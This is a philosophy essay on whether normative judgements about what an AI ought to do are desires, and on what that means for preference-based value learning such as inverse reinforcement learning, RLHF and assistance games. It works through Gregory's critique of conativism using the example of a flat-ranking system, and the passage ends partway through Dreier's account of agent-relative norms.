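# Judging that an agent ought to act and wanting it to: the difference and what it means for value learning

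## Judgements, desires and what value learning tries to learn

Value learning is the attempt to give an AI system its aims by inferring them from what people choose, what they say, or how they rate the system's outputs. The dominant methods infer preferences. But people also hold views about what an AI system ought to do, and philosophers have disagreed for about a century over whether such a view is a kind of desire. The disagreement matters in practice when someone tries to learn these views from data, because a method for learning desires will detect a view only if the view is a desire or is revealed by one.

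Suppose Maya has applied for a flat, and the letting agency uses an AI system to rank the many applicants. Maya thinks the system ought to rank them by date of application, but she also wants it to put her first. She applied some days after the flat was advertised, so a ranking by date would place her well down the list. She therefore wants a ranking that she thinks the system ought not to produce. She has made no mistake in reasoning, and she need not be a hypocrite, since she may freely admit that she is hoping for a result she has no claim to. If she had been the first to apply, her judgement and her desire would have favoured the same ranking, and an observer would have had no reason to distinguish them.

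### Judgement, desire and preference

Gregory (2017), in *Are All Normative Judgments Desire-Like?*, uses "judgement" for the state of mind, whatever it turns out to be, of a person who holds that something is good, bad, right, wrong or justified. A *normative judgement* in this sense is the state of holding that someone ought to do something or has reason to do it. In ordinary English, "Maya judges that the system ought to rank by date" suggests that Maya believes something, but Gregory's usage leaves that open because it is the point in dispute. Normative judgements also need not be moral. For example, the judgement that a friend ought to see a dentist is about what is prudent.

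*Desire* has several rival definitions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held is that to desire that something be so is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. A person can have this disposition and never act on it. Someone who craves a mango but cannot face going to the shop still wants the mango, because she would get one if it were less trouble. By this definition Maya wants to be first, because she would be disposed to phone the agency or send a reference from her last landlord if she believed that either would move her up.

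Maya may learn that nothing she does can affect the list. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder has used a similar case against the definition. In his case, a person wants a committee to decide in her favour regardless of what she does, so she apparently has a desire but there is no action it could dispose her to take. Defenders of the definition reply either that this is a wish and not strictly a desire, or that she still has the disposition but reasonable people seldom act on it. The dispute matters little for Maya, because she would act if she saw a way.

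Some philosophers define desire by pleasure, so that people want to be first if they are disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to them that they are first. Others define it by value, so that wanting something is believing it good. The definition by value would almost settle by definition whether Maya's judgement is a desire. The definition by action leaves that open, which is a reason to use it. Under that definition, the judgement is a desire if and only if it disposes Maya, by itself, to get the system to rank by date. John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon, among others, would object that this definition treats two different states as one, because they hold that a judgement about what is good or obligatory can move a person to act and still be very different from a desire.

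Another way to distinguish desires from beliefs, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe, is that beliefs are supposed to match the world and desires are supposed to change it. If Maya believes that she is ninth on the list and the list has her twentieth, her belief is wrong and she should drop it. If she wants to be first and the list has her twentieth, her desire is unfulfilled but not wrong. Philosophers call this difference *direction of fit*, but they disagree about what it literally means. On one reading, beliefs ought to conform to the world and the world ought to conform to desires. On another, the difference is causal: the world tends to produce true beliefs, and desires tend to produce a world that satisfies them. Some philosophers also allow for states with both directions of fit, called "besires".

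Maya's judgement is hard to classify by this test alone. It resembles a want in that, when the system fails to rank by date, she keeps the judgement and thinks the system has gone wrong. But if somebody pointed out that ranking by date shuts out people who work nights and cannot watch for new advertisements, she might conclude that she had been mistaken about what the system ought to do. People do not usually speak of being mistaken in simply wanting something.

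A *preference* is comparative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a person's own evaluation of one thing relative to another. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to minds, but economists have largely not followed him. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, observes that asking somebody about her preferences can mean asking what she would choose, what she likes more, or what she considers the better option. Which question a waiter asks about a menu hardly matters, but it does matter which one Maya is asked. If she is shown two lists, one ordered by date and one with her name at the top, she will like the second better but may well think the first is better.

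Hausman takes preferences in economics to be judgements that one thing is better than another, all things considered, a view that *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) reports and rejects. AI research has inherited this loose use of the word. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that a preference is, mathematically, just an ordering of two options, which can be read as a disposition to choose, a liking, or an all-things-considered judgement. If we read it as a judgement, Maya's view about the date order counts as a preference by definition. To keep the question open, the word needs a narrower sense, in which preferring one list to another means wanting it more.

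### Judgements about oneself and about others

Someone who judges that she ought to go to Sweden will, one expects, feel some inclination to go. If she judges that her friend ought to go, she may have no desire for the friend to go, and may much prefer that the friend stay. Gregory builds his paper on this contrast between *self-regarding* judgements, which are about what the judge ought to do, and *other-regarding* judgements, which are about what another agent ought to do.

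The distinction has nothing to do with selfishness. Maya's judgement that she ought to be truthful about her income on the application form is self-regarding, though it may well cost her the flat. (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use "self-regarding" in a different sense, for preferences about what would be best for oneself alone. In their sense it is Maya's want to be first that is self-regarding.)

A person's judgement about what an AI system ought to do is other-regarding, because it is about something other than that person. Someone who doubts that ranking software can have duties may prefer to read Maya's judgement as a judgement that the agency ought to run a system that ranks by date, but this is still about somebody other than Maya. A paid rater who thinks that a chatbot ought to have declined a request is also making an other-regarding judgement. Engineers are a partial exception, because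 an engineer at the agency can judge that she herself ought to make the system rank by date, which is a judgement about her own conduct. But most of the people whose choices and ratings a system learns from are not the people who build it.

### Cognitivism, non-cognitivism and conativism

*Cognitivism* is the view that normative judgements are beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* describes cognitivists as holding that moral sentences can be true or false and that accepting a moral judgement typically means believing something. Cognitivists need not think that any moral belief is true. Error theorists, for example, are cognitivists who think all moral claims are false. For a cognitivist, Maya's judgement that the system ought to rank by date is a belief, much like her belief that the flat has two bedrooms.

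*Non-cognitivism* denies this. Non-cognitivists usually claim that moral sentences have no substantial truth conditions, and that the states of mind these sentences express are not beliefs but attitudes closer to desire, approval or disapproval. The second claim is the one that bears on value learning. Non-cognitivists disagree about which attitude moral sentences express. Emotivists compare it to an emotion, while Allan Gibbard proposed the acceptance of a system of norms, and later a state more like planning. Many non-cognitivists have also softened their position. Quasi-realists, named after Simon Blackburn's version of the theory, want to keep the ordinary practice of treating moral judgements as true or false, and some accept that these judgements are beliefs in a thin sense. But they still deny that moral judgements are fundamentally beliefs that describe how things are.

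Non-cognitivists think a moral claim expresses an attitude, much as booing does. A person who boos a referee expresses dislike without asserting that she dislikes anything. Non-cognitivism is easily confused with the view that moral claims report the speaker's feelings. If "the system ought to rank by date" meant "I approve of its ranking by date", Maya would be stating a belief about herself, true or false like any other, so that view is a form of cognitivism.

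*Conativism* is Gregory's label for the view that all normative judgements are desires. It is a more definite kind of non-cognitivism, because it says what judgements are as well as denying that they are beliefs. A non-cognitivist can reject conativism, for instance by holding that judgements are a third kind of state, neither belief nor desire. The best-known argument for conativism is that normative judgements can move people to act and that only desires can do that. Because Gregory is concerned with the power to motivate, he also directs his objections at those who say that normative judgements are not strictly desires but motivate exactly as desires do. For a conativist, Maya's judgement is a desire of some sort, and the simplest candidate is a desire that the system rank by date.

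### How value learning works

LessWrong's *Value Learning*, an entry in the wiki of an online forum about rationality and AI, traces the proposal to Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper "Learning What to Value". Dewey was worried about plain reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Such a system may come to maximise the reward in ways that conflict with what people value. Dewey proposed giving the system a pool of candidate utility functions instead of a single one. A utility function is a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. Each candidate *U* has a probability, P(*U* | *h*), that depends on the history *h* of what the system has done and observed. To assess an action, the system multiplies the action's value under each candidate by that candidate's probability and adds the results. As the history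 grows, the probabilities shift towards the candidates that fit it.

Most later methods work with a *reward function*, which gives a number to each action in each situation. The worth of a whole course of events is then the sum of the numbers along the way:

U(ξ) = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

Here ξ is the course of events, s₁ the situation at the first step, a₁ the action taken in it, and so on to the last step, T.

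In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and the system works out how to behave. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead starts from a person's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, assuming that she acts at least roughly so as to get as much reward as she can. The usual models allow for error by making an option more probable the higher its expected value. If a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges, the algorithm may infer that she values an apple more than an orange, but only with some further constraint. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, a utility function that gives a value of one to exactly this sequence of purchases would explain them just as well, but it would be useless for predicting what she buys next week. Applied to Maya, the method would use her calls to the agency and the references she sent early as data,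 and would infer that she places a high value on being near the top.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, a developer asks annotators, people who rate or compare AI outputs to produce training data, which of two outputs they favour. A separate model, the *reward model*, learns from many of these comparisons to score any output, including ones no annotator has seen. The developer then trains the AI system to produce outputs that score well. Researchers developed the method on control problems, extended it to robots, and later applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In 2024 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues called it the most prominent way of matching a system to people's preferences. The letting agency could use it by showing applicants pairs of ranked lists and asking them to pick one from each pair.

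In an *assistance game* the system's goal is to maximise a person's reward function without knowing what that function is. It acts on its uncertain estimate and revises the estimate as it sees what the person does, so it closely resembles Dewey's agent. For example, a flat-hunting assistant might think it 70 per cent likely that Maya cares most about a short journey to work and 30 per cent likely that she cares most about a quiet street. It has one flat of each kind to show her, and the right one is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0. Showing her the flat with the short journey has an expected value of 0.7. If she answers truthfully and the time and annoyance of the question reduce the value to her by 0.1, asking first has an expected value of 0.9, so the assistant asks.

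In all three methods the reward function represents what a person prefers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this approach "preferentist" and think it is a mistake for any system with a broad remit. They also complain that researchers use "reward" indiscriminately for preferences, goals, intentions, desires and values. IEAI (2026), an institute for the ethics of AI in Munich, likewise counts reward modelling and RLHF as ways of optimising for preference satisfaction, but it lists preferences, instructions, interests and values as distinct things a system might be aligned to. Maya's judgement would go under preferences if it is a desire that the system rank by date, but would fit more naturally under values if it is a belief that the system ought to do so.

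### The dilemma

If conativism is true, Maya has two conflicting desires about the list, like someone who wants both to sleep late and to catch the early train. Learning her judgement is then part of learning her preferences. It needs no new kind of method, only enough data and a model that can represent both desires. The designers need not ask whether to follow her judgement or her want, because the question is only which of two things she wants more. This may be too simple. Maya may badly want the flat and care only slightly whether a computer treats a few dozen strangers in the right order. A system that serves her preferences will then put her first, and her view that it ought not to will have counted for about as much as any other mild preference.

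If her judgement is not a desire, the problem is different, because even a complete record of Maya's preferences may contain no trace of the judgement. It may contain one, since judgements and desires often go together. Many people who think that a queue ought to be respected also want it respected, and their choices will show it. But if Maya has no such desire, a method that finds only desires will miss her judgement. Designers who care what she thinks must then learn her judgement in some other way. Her judgement and her preferences recommend different lists, so the designers will have to choose between them. More data about her preferences will not settle that choice, because they are deciding whether to follow those preferences.

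Gregory favours a third possibility, that some normative judgements are desires and others are not. His main example is *desire-as-belief*, the view that desiring to do something just is believing that one has a reason to do it. He defends this view against a range of objections, including the one from direction of fit, in another paper, *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* If desire-as-belief is right, a person's judgements about her own reasons are desires, but her judgements about what other agents ought to do are not.

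On this view, Maya's judgement that she has reason to be truthful on the form is one of her desires, so it can show up in her choices, and a preference learner could in principle find it there. Her judgement that the system ought to rank by date is not a desire, so the designers face the same choice about it as they would if no judgement were a desire. Her case is not unusual, because designers most often want to know how the system ought to behave, and for nearly everyone they ask, that is a question about what someone or something else ought to do.

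## The argument from motivation and judgements about other people

The best-known reason for thinking that normative judgements are desires is that people act on them. Someone who decides that she ought to visit her aunt will often get up and go, and her beliefs about the bus timetable would not by themselves have got her out of the chair. Philosophers call the argument that starts from this observation the *motivation argument*. Gregory puts it in three lines:

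1. Normative judgements can motivate.
2. Only desires can motivate.
3. So normative judgements are desires.

He finds versions of it in Simon Blackburn's *Spreading the Word* (1984), Allan Gibbard's *Thinking How to Live* (2003), and older work by Charles Stevenson and R. M. Hare. Most non-cognitivists now call moral judgements beliefs, but on their view "belief" is like "jade", a word people use for two different minerals. Beddor explains in *Noncognitivism and Epistemic Evaluations* that "belief", on this view, covers both ordinary beliefs and states that work much like desires.

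### The case for the premises

The argument has the same form as "H₂O can quench thirst, only water can quench thirst, so H₂O is water." Both arguments are about powers, which a thing can have without exercising them. A glass of water can quench thirst even if nobody drinks it. Likewise, judgements can have the power to motivate even if people often ignore them.

Understood this way, the claim that judgements can motivate is hard to deny. Maya enters her true income on the application form, although a higher figure would help her and, as far as she knows, the agency never checks. If asked why, she would say that she ought to tell the truth, and most people would accept that explanation. Gregory suspects that anyone who resists this explanation does so only because of a theory they already hold.

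The claim that only desires can motivate is called the *Humean theory of motivation*, after David Hume. Michael Smith defended it in *The Moral Problem* (1994) by appeal to direction of fit. Roughly, anyone who acts on a motive has a goal, and having a goal means being in a state that the world has to match, which is the direction of fit of a desire. Gregory replies that this would show only that whatever motivates has a desire's direction of fit. A state with both directions of fit might motivate and also be a belief. He prefers to defend the theory by its simplicity. If desires and beliefs about means are enough to explain everything people do, there is no need to add anything else. For example, Maya phones the agency because she wants to be higher on the list and believes that a call would help.

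One might object that beliefs about means then help to motivate too, so the argument shows only that a judgement is either a desire or a belief about means. Gregory replies that judgements can motivate in a way that beliefs about means cannot, which is presumably what people had in mind. Maya's belief that a call would help motivates her only if she wants what the call might bring, whereas her judgement that she ought to be truthful seems able to motivate her without a further desire.

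The Humean theory is a stronger or weaker claim depending on how desire is defined. If a desire is any state that disposes its holder to act, the theory is close to true by definition, and the argument depends almost entirely on the claim that judgements can motivate. If desires are narrower, such as felt longings, the theory is a much stronger claim and has more opponents.

The conclusion also raises a problem, even for judgements about oneself. Beddor points out that people can know that stealing is wrong. Someone can know that she is thirsty, but her thirst is not knowledge. Anyone who takes the judgement to be a desire has to explain this difference. Beddor thinks a non-cognitivist can do so by holding that moral beliefs function just as other beliefs do but rest entirely on desire-like states. This view is quite different from the simple claim that the judgement is a desire.

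### How closely judgement and motivation are connected

Philosophers often start from the stronger claim that anyone who judges that she ought to do something necessarily has some motivation to do it. This is the extreme form of judgement internalism, the view that such judgements have a built-in connection with motivation, and some philosophers call it the "mad dog" form. Suppose that after forty unsuccessful applications Maya lies on the sofa with no motivation to answer the agency's email by five o'clock, not even a motivation outweighed by a stronger desire. She may still sincerely judge that she ought to answer it. A defender could insist that she does not make the judgement, but it is hard to see what evidence there would be for this apart from the theory. If such a case is possible, the connection is not necessary. Beddor's summary of the standard argument relies on a necessary connection,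 though he notes that philosophers still dispute whether there is one.

A more cautious claim is that the judgement normally comes with motivation, or does so in anyone who is rational. Maya on the sofa is not a counterexample to this claim, since exhaustion is not her normal state and her apathy may not be rational. But the cautious claim does not imply that the judgement is a desire. People who believe that it is raining are normally motivated to take an umbrella because they also want to stay dry, and nobody infers that their belief about the rain is a desire. A normative judgement might likewise motivate through a separate desire, such as a desire to do whatever one ought, though philosophers dispute whether a separate desire explains moral motivation well. Smith accepted a version of the cautious claim in *The Moral Problem* while treating moral judgements as beliefs.

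This is why Gregory speaks of a power to motivate. His version allows for Maya on the sofa, because a power can go unused. It also implies that when there is motivation, it comes from the judgement itself, which the cautious claim leaves out. One could add to the cautious claim that rational people act from their judgements. Gregory thinks this may well be true, but adding it would commit the conativist to a view about rationality without improving the argument.

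### Judgements about what somebody else ought to do

"Normative judgements can motivate" might mean that all of them can or only that some can. "Mushrooms can kill", for example, is true even if the ones in the supermarket can't. Conativism is a view about all normative judgements, so the argument supports it only if all of them can motivate. But Maya's truthfulness and her unanswered email both involve a judgement about what she herself ought to do.

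In Gregory's first, deliberately ordinary example of a judgement about someone else, Jane judges that Jeff ought to buy his child a birthday present. Gregory claims that this judgement cannot motivate Jane to do anything.

Jane might remind Jeff, or offer to pick something up for him. According to Gregory, she would do so because she also judges that she ought to help other people do their duty, and infers that she ought to help Jeff. He treats similar cases the same way. If Jane thinks that Jeff ought to keep his promises, and avoids him because he does not, she is moved by the judgement that she ought not to trust people who break promises. If she thinks that he ought to invest his money better, and will not lend him any, she is acting on a judgement about how she ought to lend.

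The judgement about Jeff may still have played a part, as a conativist might answer, but ordinary beliefs can play the same part. Once Jane judges that she ought to remind Jeff in time, her belief that the birthday is on Friday also helps lead her to phone on Thursday, and that belief is plainly not a desire. To show that the judgement about Jeff is a desire, a conativist would have to show that it can motivate Jane without any judgement about what she herself ought to do.

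People do sometimes talk as though a judgement about what someone else ought to do could explain their own action by itself. A guest who has hidden a drunken friend's car keys may say only that he ought not to drive, and this sounds like a complete explanation. Gregory would presumably reply that she leaves out the thought that she ought to stop him because everyone takes it for granted. That is plausible, but a critic can similarly suggest that perhaps Maya's judgement that she ought to be truthful on the form moves her only because she also wants to do what she ought. Gregory has to hold that the guest really has the unstated thought, but that the critic has invented Maya's extra desire. The birthday present example is therefore not enough by itself, and in his starkest examples what the other person ought to do conflicts with the judge's own aims.

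In the most extreme case, Jane is a consistent egoist. She thinks that everyone ought to promote only their own well-being, and so that Jeff ought to use and abuse her. This judgement does not motivate her at all. She may even believe that she could get Jeff to act this way by anonymously sending him the works of Ayn Rand, a novelist who praised selfishness, and still feel no temptation to send them. This detail matters because a desire usually motivates only when its holder has some idea of how to satisfy it, and Jane has one. Brian Medlin doubted whether anyone can consistently hold egoism as a view about everybody, but the remaining cases do not require an egoist.

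In a *prisoner's dilemma*, the police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each the same deal. If both keep quiet, they get one year each, and if both confess, they get five years each. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so Jane, one of the suspects, may judge that her partner ought to confess. But Jane will serve five or ten years if her partner confesses, and one year or none if her partner keeps quiet, so she has reason to hope that her partner won't do what Jane thinks she ought to do. Gregory adds a case from ordinary morality, in which a woman thinks that a stranger ought to save his own mother instead of hers, but doesn't want him to.

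All three cases involve an *agent-relative* norm, one that gives different people different aims. "Save your own mother" gives the woman and the stranger different people to save. If she accepts the norm and acts on it, she will try to save her own mother. The norm does not also give her the stranger's aim, and the two aims conflict when rescuers can reach only one of the mothers. A norm such as "save as many people as possible" gives everyone the same aim, and anyone who adopts that aim will usually want others to pursue it too. If all norms were like that, it would be much harder to find people who judge that others ought to do something and want them not to. But as Gregory points out, people take many moral and prudential norms to be agent-relative.

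A footballer who has handled the ball in his own penalty area, for example, may think that the referee ought to award a penalty and hope very much that she does not. The rule requires the referee to award it, but it does not require the player to want her to. Similarly, Maya thinks that the agency and its system are responsible for fair ranking, but she does not think that applicants have a duty to hope for it.

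A conativist may reply that judgements about others can motivate us but don't in cases like Jane's, just as Maya's judgement didn't motivate her on the sofa. But Maya would have answered the email if she had been less exhausted. Gregory objects that under no conditions would the bare thought that her partner ought to confess move Jane to do something about it. Jane's inaction isn't weakness of will either. If it were, and if weakness of will is irrational, a prisoner who didn't try to talk her partner into confessing would be irrational, which is hard to believe.

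So far, the examples show only that the motivation argument fails to establish conativism, which might be true for some other reason. Gregory thinks they also count against conativism directly. If desires are by definition states that can motivate, and Jane's judgement cannot motivate, then it is not a desire. A conativist could abandon that definition and allow desires that never motivate, but Gregory still finds it implausible that Jane must have some desire about the birthday present. She may kindly hope that Jeff buys one, spitefully hope that he does not, or regard it as none of her business.

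The conativist could also reply that the desire exists but a stronger one hides it. Perhaps the woman has a faint wish for the stranger to do right by his mother, but does not notice it because she is so afraid for her own. People are not good at detecting their own faint wishes, so cases of conflict cannot rule this out. The birthday present case is more useful because Jane has nothing at stake that could hide a wish for Jeff to buy one.

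Maya's case becomes similar if she no longer has a stake in the result. Suppose she finds another flat and withdraws her application, and the agency then invites former applicants to tick a box to say how the system ought to order the list. If her judgement is a desire, she should normally feel at least a slight pull towards ticking "by date". She may, but she might also delete the message and think no more about it, and nobody would conclude that she had changed her mind about how the system ought to rank people. A determined conativist can deny that someone so indifferent still holds the judgement. Gregory can say little in reply except that the description is plausible, though it does seem very plausible.

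The examples don't refute a narrower version of the argument, which Gregory restricts to judgements that a person could express by saying "I have reason to do this". These judgements can motivate, and only desires can motivate, so these judgements are desires. This conclusion fits desire-as-belief and doesn't apply to judgements like Jane's about Jeff.

### The reply from blame

People are often ready to blame someone they think has acted wrongly. Philosophers call blame, guilt and similar responses *reactive attitudes*, and Gregory cites Blackburn's *Ruling Passions* (1998) and Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) for the idea that these attitudes are an important part of morality. A conativist can try to use them to argue that judgements about other people involve a desire.

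One way to defend conativism is to treat blame as evidence of desire. On this view, if Jane is ready to blame Jeff for forgetting the present, she must have wanted him to buy it. Gregory answers that conativists must still claim that people necessarily want others to do as they ought, and the cases of the egoist and the prisoner make that very implausible, however people are disposed to blame. The footballer, for example, may think the referee careless for missing his handball and still be delighted that she missed it.

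The conativist can avoid this problem by identifying the judgement with a desire to blame. Jane's judgement would then be a desire to blame Jeff if he does not buy the present, and she could have that desire without wanting him to buy it. Gregory objects that people sometimes judge an act to be wrong but blameless. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because someone else mislabelled the bottle might be an example. This is not a strong objection, because the conativist can say that Jane wants to blame only people who do wrong without an excuse. Gregory is willing to set the objection aside.

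Gregory's objection from prudence is better. Jane may judge that prudence requires Jeff to buy new running shoes, yet not care whether he buys them or whether anyone tells him off if he doesn't. A conativist who replies that only moral judgements are desires to blame has given up conativism. Gregory also thinks that non-cognitivists who divide judgements into two states of mind will find it harder to explain how one judgement can contradict another.

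If the claim were restricted to moral judgements, however, it would still cover Maya's judgement about the list, which is about fairness. Gregory's remaining example does apply to moral judgements. He imagines a culture of utilitarians, who judge actions by how much good they do. They consider blame counterproductive and have no inclination to blame anyone, but they still have many views about what people ought to do. If such a culture is possible, judging that someone ought to act cannot be the same as wanting to blame him if he does not.

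This depends on a contestable intuition. Someone who thinks that blame is essential to morality can reply that these people have opinions about which actions are better and worse, but none about what is morally wrong. Gregory claims only that if we found a culture without the concept of blame, it would be far from clear that it had no normative concepts at all. That is a sufficient objection to the view that every normative judgement is a desire to blame, but it is less decisive against the narrower view that judgements of moral wrongness are.

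Suppose that the system puts Maya first. She still thinks that it ought to have ranked by date, but she is relieved, and she may not want to criticise the agency, let alone the software, or to see anyone else do so. A conativist can say that her relief outweighs a desire to blame, which is as hard to disprove as the hidden wish about the stranger's mother. Even if this is true, it would be of limited help in learning her judgement from her choices. A desire to blame might lead her to complain about the list, but it need not make her choose the list ranked by date when the agency offers her both lists.

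Gibbard has a different defence that does not depend on blame. He holds that Jane's judgement about Jeff is a plan for what to do in Jeff's place.

### "Ought to do" and "ought to be"

Philosophers often distinguish what someone *ought to do*, as in "Jeff ought to buy a present", from what *ought to be*, as in "There ought to be less suffering in the world", which doesn't require anyone in particular to act. In *Ought, Agents, and Actions*, Mark Schroeder (2010) calls the first sense of "ought" *deliberative* and the second *evaluative*. (He is not the Timothy Schroeder who writes about desire.) The deliberative "ought" relates an agent to an action. In the evaluative sense, to say that something ought to be so means roughly that it would be so if things were ideal.

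His main example is Luckless Larry, whose parents and siblings have died, whose wife has left him, and who has lost his job and his health insurance just as he needs expensive treatment for kidney disease. If anyone deserves some luck, Larry does, so there is a perfectly good sense in which he ought to win the lottery. But if he came to a friend to ask what he ought to do, "win the lottery" would be a useless answer. Schroeder lists five marks of the "ought" that Larry is asking about:

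- it matters directly for advice;
- it settles the question of what to do;
- the person is accountable if he does not comply;
- he must be able to comply;
- it is closely related to obligation.

None of these holds of Larry's winning the lottery.

Schroeder argues that "ought" is ambiguous, and part of his evidence is grammatical. "Bill seemed to kiss Lucy" means the same as "Lucy seemed to be kissed by Bill", but "Bill wants to kiss Lucy" differs from "Lucy wants to be kissed by Bill", because the first is about what Bill wants and the second about what Lucy wants. "Ought" can behave like either verb. "Bill ought to kiss Lucy" works as advice to Bill, but "Lucy ought to be kissed by Bill" does not. If Bill and Lucy are film characters who are obviously suited to each other but never meet, though, someone in the audience could use either sentence to say that the two ought to get together,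 and nobody would think that Bill had failed in a duty.

Finlay and Snedegar (2014), in *One Ought Too Many*, propose instead that "ought" has a single meaning. It always favours one possibility over certain alternatives, and the readings differ because the alternatives do. The sentence can answer Bill's question about what to do if the alternatives are things he could do, such as kissing Lucy, hugging her or shaking her hand, but not if they are different people kissing Lucy. They explain the passive sentence by its emphasis. A speaker who chooses the longer form must have some reason for it, and listeners will tend to think of alternatives in which somebody other than Bill kisses her. They also think the passive sentence may sometimes have the deliberative sense. For example, the host of a dating show, about to reveal which contestant has to kiss Lucy, could announce that she "ought to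 be kissed by… Bill".

Skibra (2022), in *Ought and agency*, traces the difference to the words that follow "ought", which on one reading carry extra information about who is acting. He accepts Schroeder's criticisms of an earlier theory of this kind and offers a replacement. In one of his examples, Tom promised to dance with Bill but has neglected him all evening. Tom ought to dance with Bill, but it seems wrong to say that Bill ought to dance with Tom, even though one cannot happen without the other. Bronfman and Dowell (2014), in *The Language of Reasons and Ought*, defend a standard theory from linguistics, associated with Angelika Kratzer, against Schroeder's ambiguity theory and other rivals. The question about desire does not depend on where the difference comes from, only on the fact that speakers can use the same sentence to make two different claims.

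The distinction affects how plausible conativism is, because Gregory's starkest counterexamples depend on the deliberative sense of "ought". Jane thinks that her partner ought to confess, given her partner's interest in a short sentence. She need not think that it ought to be the case that her partner confesses, in the sense that the world would be better for it. Judgements about what ought to be the case do not assign aims to particular people, so they do not give rise to conflicts in the same way that agent-relative norms do.

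Such a judgement is also closer to a wish. In *The Ethics of Agency* (2025), Michael Smith describes the emotivists of the 1930s as holding that fundamental moral judgements express desires about how the world is to be. That account suits "there ought to be less suffering" but is strained when applied to "my partner ought to confess". The emotivists could also explain how people revise such judgements. According to Smith, they thought that a non-fundamental judgement combines a desire with a belief about what would satisfy it. Maya might want people to have an equal chance of a flat and believe that ranking by date would give them one. The objection about people who work nights would then remove that belief, changing her judgement about the list but not her underlying desire.

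Even so, a person can judge that something ought to be without any obvious desire for it. Someone with a ticket in the same lottery can think that Larry ought to win but want to win herself, though perhaps she also has a weaker wish that he should win. An envious or very tired person might think that he ought to win and yet be wholly indifferent when he did. That would be odd, but the motivation argument gives no reason to say that she has misdescribed her own view. The argument starts from the way people can be moved to act by their judgements about what they themselves ought to do, and the judgement that Larry ought to win is not about what she ought to do.

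### What "ought" means when the subject is a machine

Maya's claim that the system ought to rank by date could have either sense. Schroeder thinks the deliberative sense requires a subject that is an agent or a suitable recipient of advice. A meeting that ought to start at noon, for example, is not accountable for starting late. The ranking software can sort by date, so it meets the ability requirement in a minimal sense, but nobody gives it advice, and people it ranks unfairly will hold the agency accountable. This suggests Maya means that it ought to be the case that the system ranks by date, which would make her judgement the kind that most resembles a wish.

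She may instead be talking about the agency. Finlay and Snedegar borrow two examples from the philosopher Matthew Chrisman, "Rump roast ought to cook slowly" and "Invitations ought to go out by post". The first can serve as advice to the cook, and the second as advice to the host. If Maya's claim works in the same way, it is a deliberative judgement about the people who run the system, and Gregory's objections apply to it in full.

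The deliberative sense of "ought" is easier to apply to more capable machines. An assistant that plans its own steps, and changes its plan when someone objects, seems a much more suitable recipient of advice than a sorting program. A person who tells the assistant that it ought to have refused a request may mean this as she would if she were talking to a colleague. Her judgement can have the deliberative sense as long as she treats the assistant as an agent, whether or not it is really accountable.

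One way to find out what Maya means is to tell her that the software cannot sort by date. If she withdraws her claim about the system, she was probably using the deliberative "ought", which requires ability. If she says that the software still ought to sort by date, and that its inability to do so is what is wrong with it, she was probably using the evaluative one. Without such a check, answers to questions about what ought to happen are hard to interpret. In an experiment by Moti Mizrahi, people judged that a person ought to do something even when she could not do it, and he took this to count against the intuitive appeal of the principle that "ought" implies "can". A published reply, *A brief note on the ambiguity of 'ought'*, objected that he had done nothing to ensure that his subjects used "ought" in the sense relevant to the principle. The same objection would apply to a survey that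 asked applicants how the ranking system ought to work. Some might use the same words to say what they wished it would do, and others to say what they thought the agency had a duty to make it do.

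## Conditional plans, self-directed preferences and decisions for others

Gregory's examples are evidence against the idea that Jane's judgement about Jeff is a desire for Jeff to buy the present. A non-cognitivist can accept them and look for some other desire-like state. James Dreier proposes a preference about what Jane herself is like. Allan Gibbard proposes a plan for what to do if she is Jeff, and Alisabeth Ayars proposes a decision that Jane makes on Jeff's behalf. Each has to explain how Jane can think that Jeff should buy the present without caring whether he does.

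### Medlin's race

Dreier was answering a puzzle from a 1957 paper by Brian Medlin. *Noncognitivism and agent-centered norms* (Ayars and Rosen, 2021) presents the puzzle in Dreier's tidier form. Tom and Harry are running a race, and winning would be best for each of them. A rational egoist thinks that everyone should do what is best for themselves, so she must judge that Tom should win and that Harry should win. Suppose that to judge that someone should do something is to prefer that they do it. If so, the egoist prefers Tom's winning to Harry's and Harry's winning to Tom's. These preferences are incoherent, so nobody can coherently be an egoist.

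Medlin took this to refute egoism. Dreier thought it was a problem for non-cognitivism instead. Egoism may well be false, but it looks like a view that someone could hold, and a theory of what normative judgements are should not rule out such views in advance. The puzzle also arises for anyone who thinks that parents should put their own children first, when children of different parents need the same thing.

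A preference for doing what is best for herself does not distinguish the egoist from an egomaniac, who thinks that everyone should serve him and has the same preference about his own actions. Nor does it distinguish her from a character whom Ayars and Rosen call the solitary shark, who thinks that he should look after himself and has no opinion about what anyone else should do. The egoist differs from both because she approves, in some sense, of Tom's winning. If this approval is not a desire for Tom to win, the non-cognitivist has to explain what it is.

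### Dreier's preference for a property

Dreier's solution, published in 1996, uses *de se* attitudes, which are attitudes about oneself as oneself. In a standard example, an amnesiac called Lingens wakes up in the library at Stanford. He could learn every fact that can be stated without words like "I" and "here", including the fact that Lingens is in that library, and still wonder whether he is Lingens. David Lewis took such cases to show that believing something about oneself is ascribing a property to oneself. Wanting can work the same way, so that someone who wants to eat an egg wants to have the property of eating an egg. In this sense the runners in a race all want the same thing, because each wants to win.

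Dreier builds the egoist's view out of such a preference:

1. The egoist prefers to have a certain property, that of making oneself as happy as one can.
2. To have this preference is to accept the general norm that everyone should make himself as happy as he can.
3. To judge that a particular person should do something is to have the preference and to believe that he can have the property only by doing that thing.

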